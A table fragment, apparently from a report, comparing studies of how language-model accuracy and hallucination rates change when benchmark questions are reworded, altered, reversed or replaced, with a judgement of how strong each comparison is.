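| Ordinary rewording (Faghih and colleagues) | Accuracy usually changes by 5 points or less, but up to 23% of questions change category | Moderate: same questions, but some answers would change by chance |
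| Difficult rewording (Yu and colleagues) | GPT-5 gets 10% of previously correct answers wrong after one rewording, and 26% in the worst of five | Moderate: some first answers were lucky, and the wording is unusual |
| Searched rewording, worst case (Liang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B fails on 10% → 37% of questions in 30 tries | Strong for the worst case: the original wording had as many tries |
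| Altered images and prompts (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 28.2% → 34.2% | Moderate: same items, but much longer prompts and unreliable grading |
| Reversed fact (Calderon and colleagues) | GPT-5 recalls 9 points fewer stored facts, or 2 points fewer if it reasons first | Strong for recall, but a failure doesn't show that the original answer was false |
| Long answers with citations (Fan and colleagues) | GPT-5 models about 1% on LongFact, 65–72% on HalluHard | Weak: different topics, format, number of turns and grading |
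| Revised question set (Artificial Analysis) | Gemini 4 Argon 15% → 4% | Weak: different questions, and the cause is unclear |
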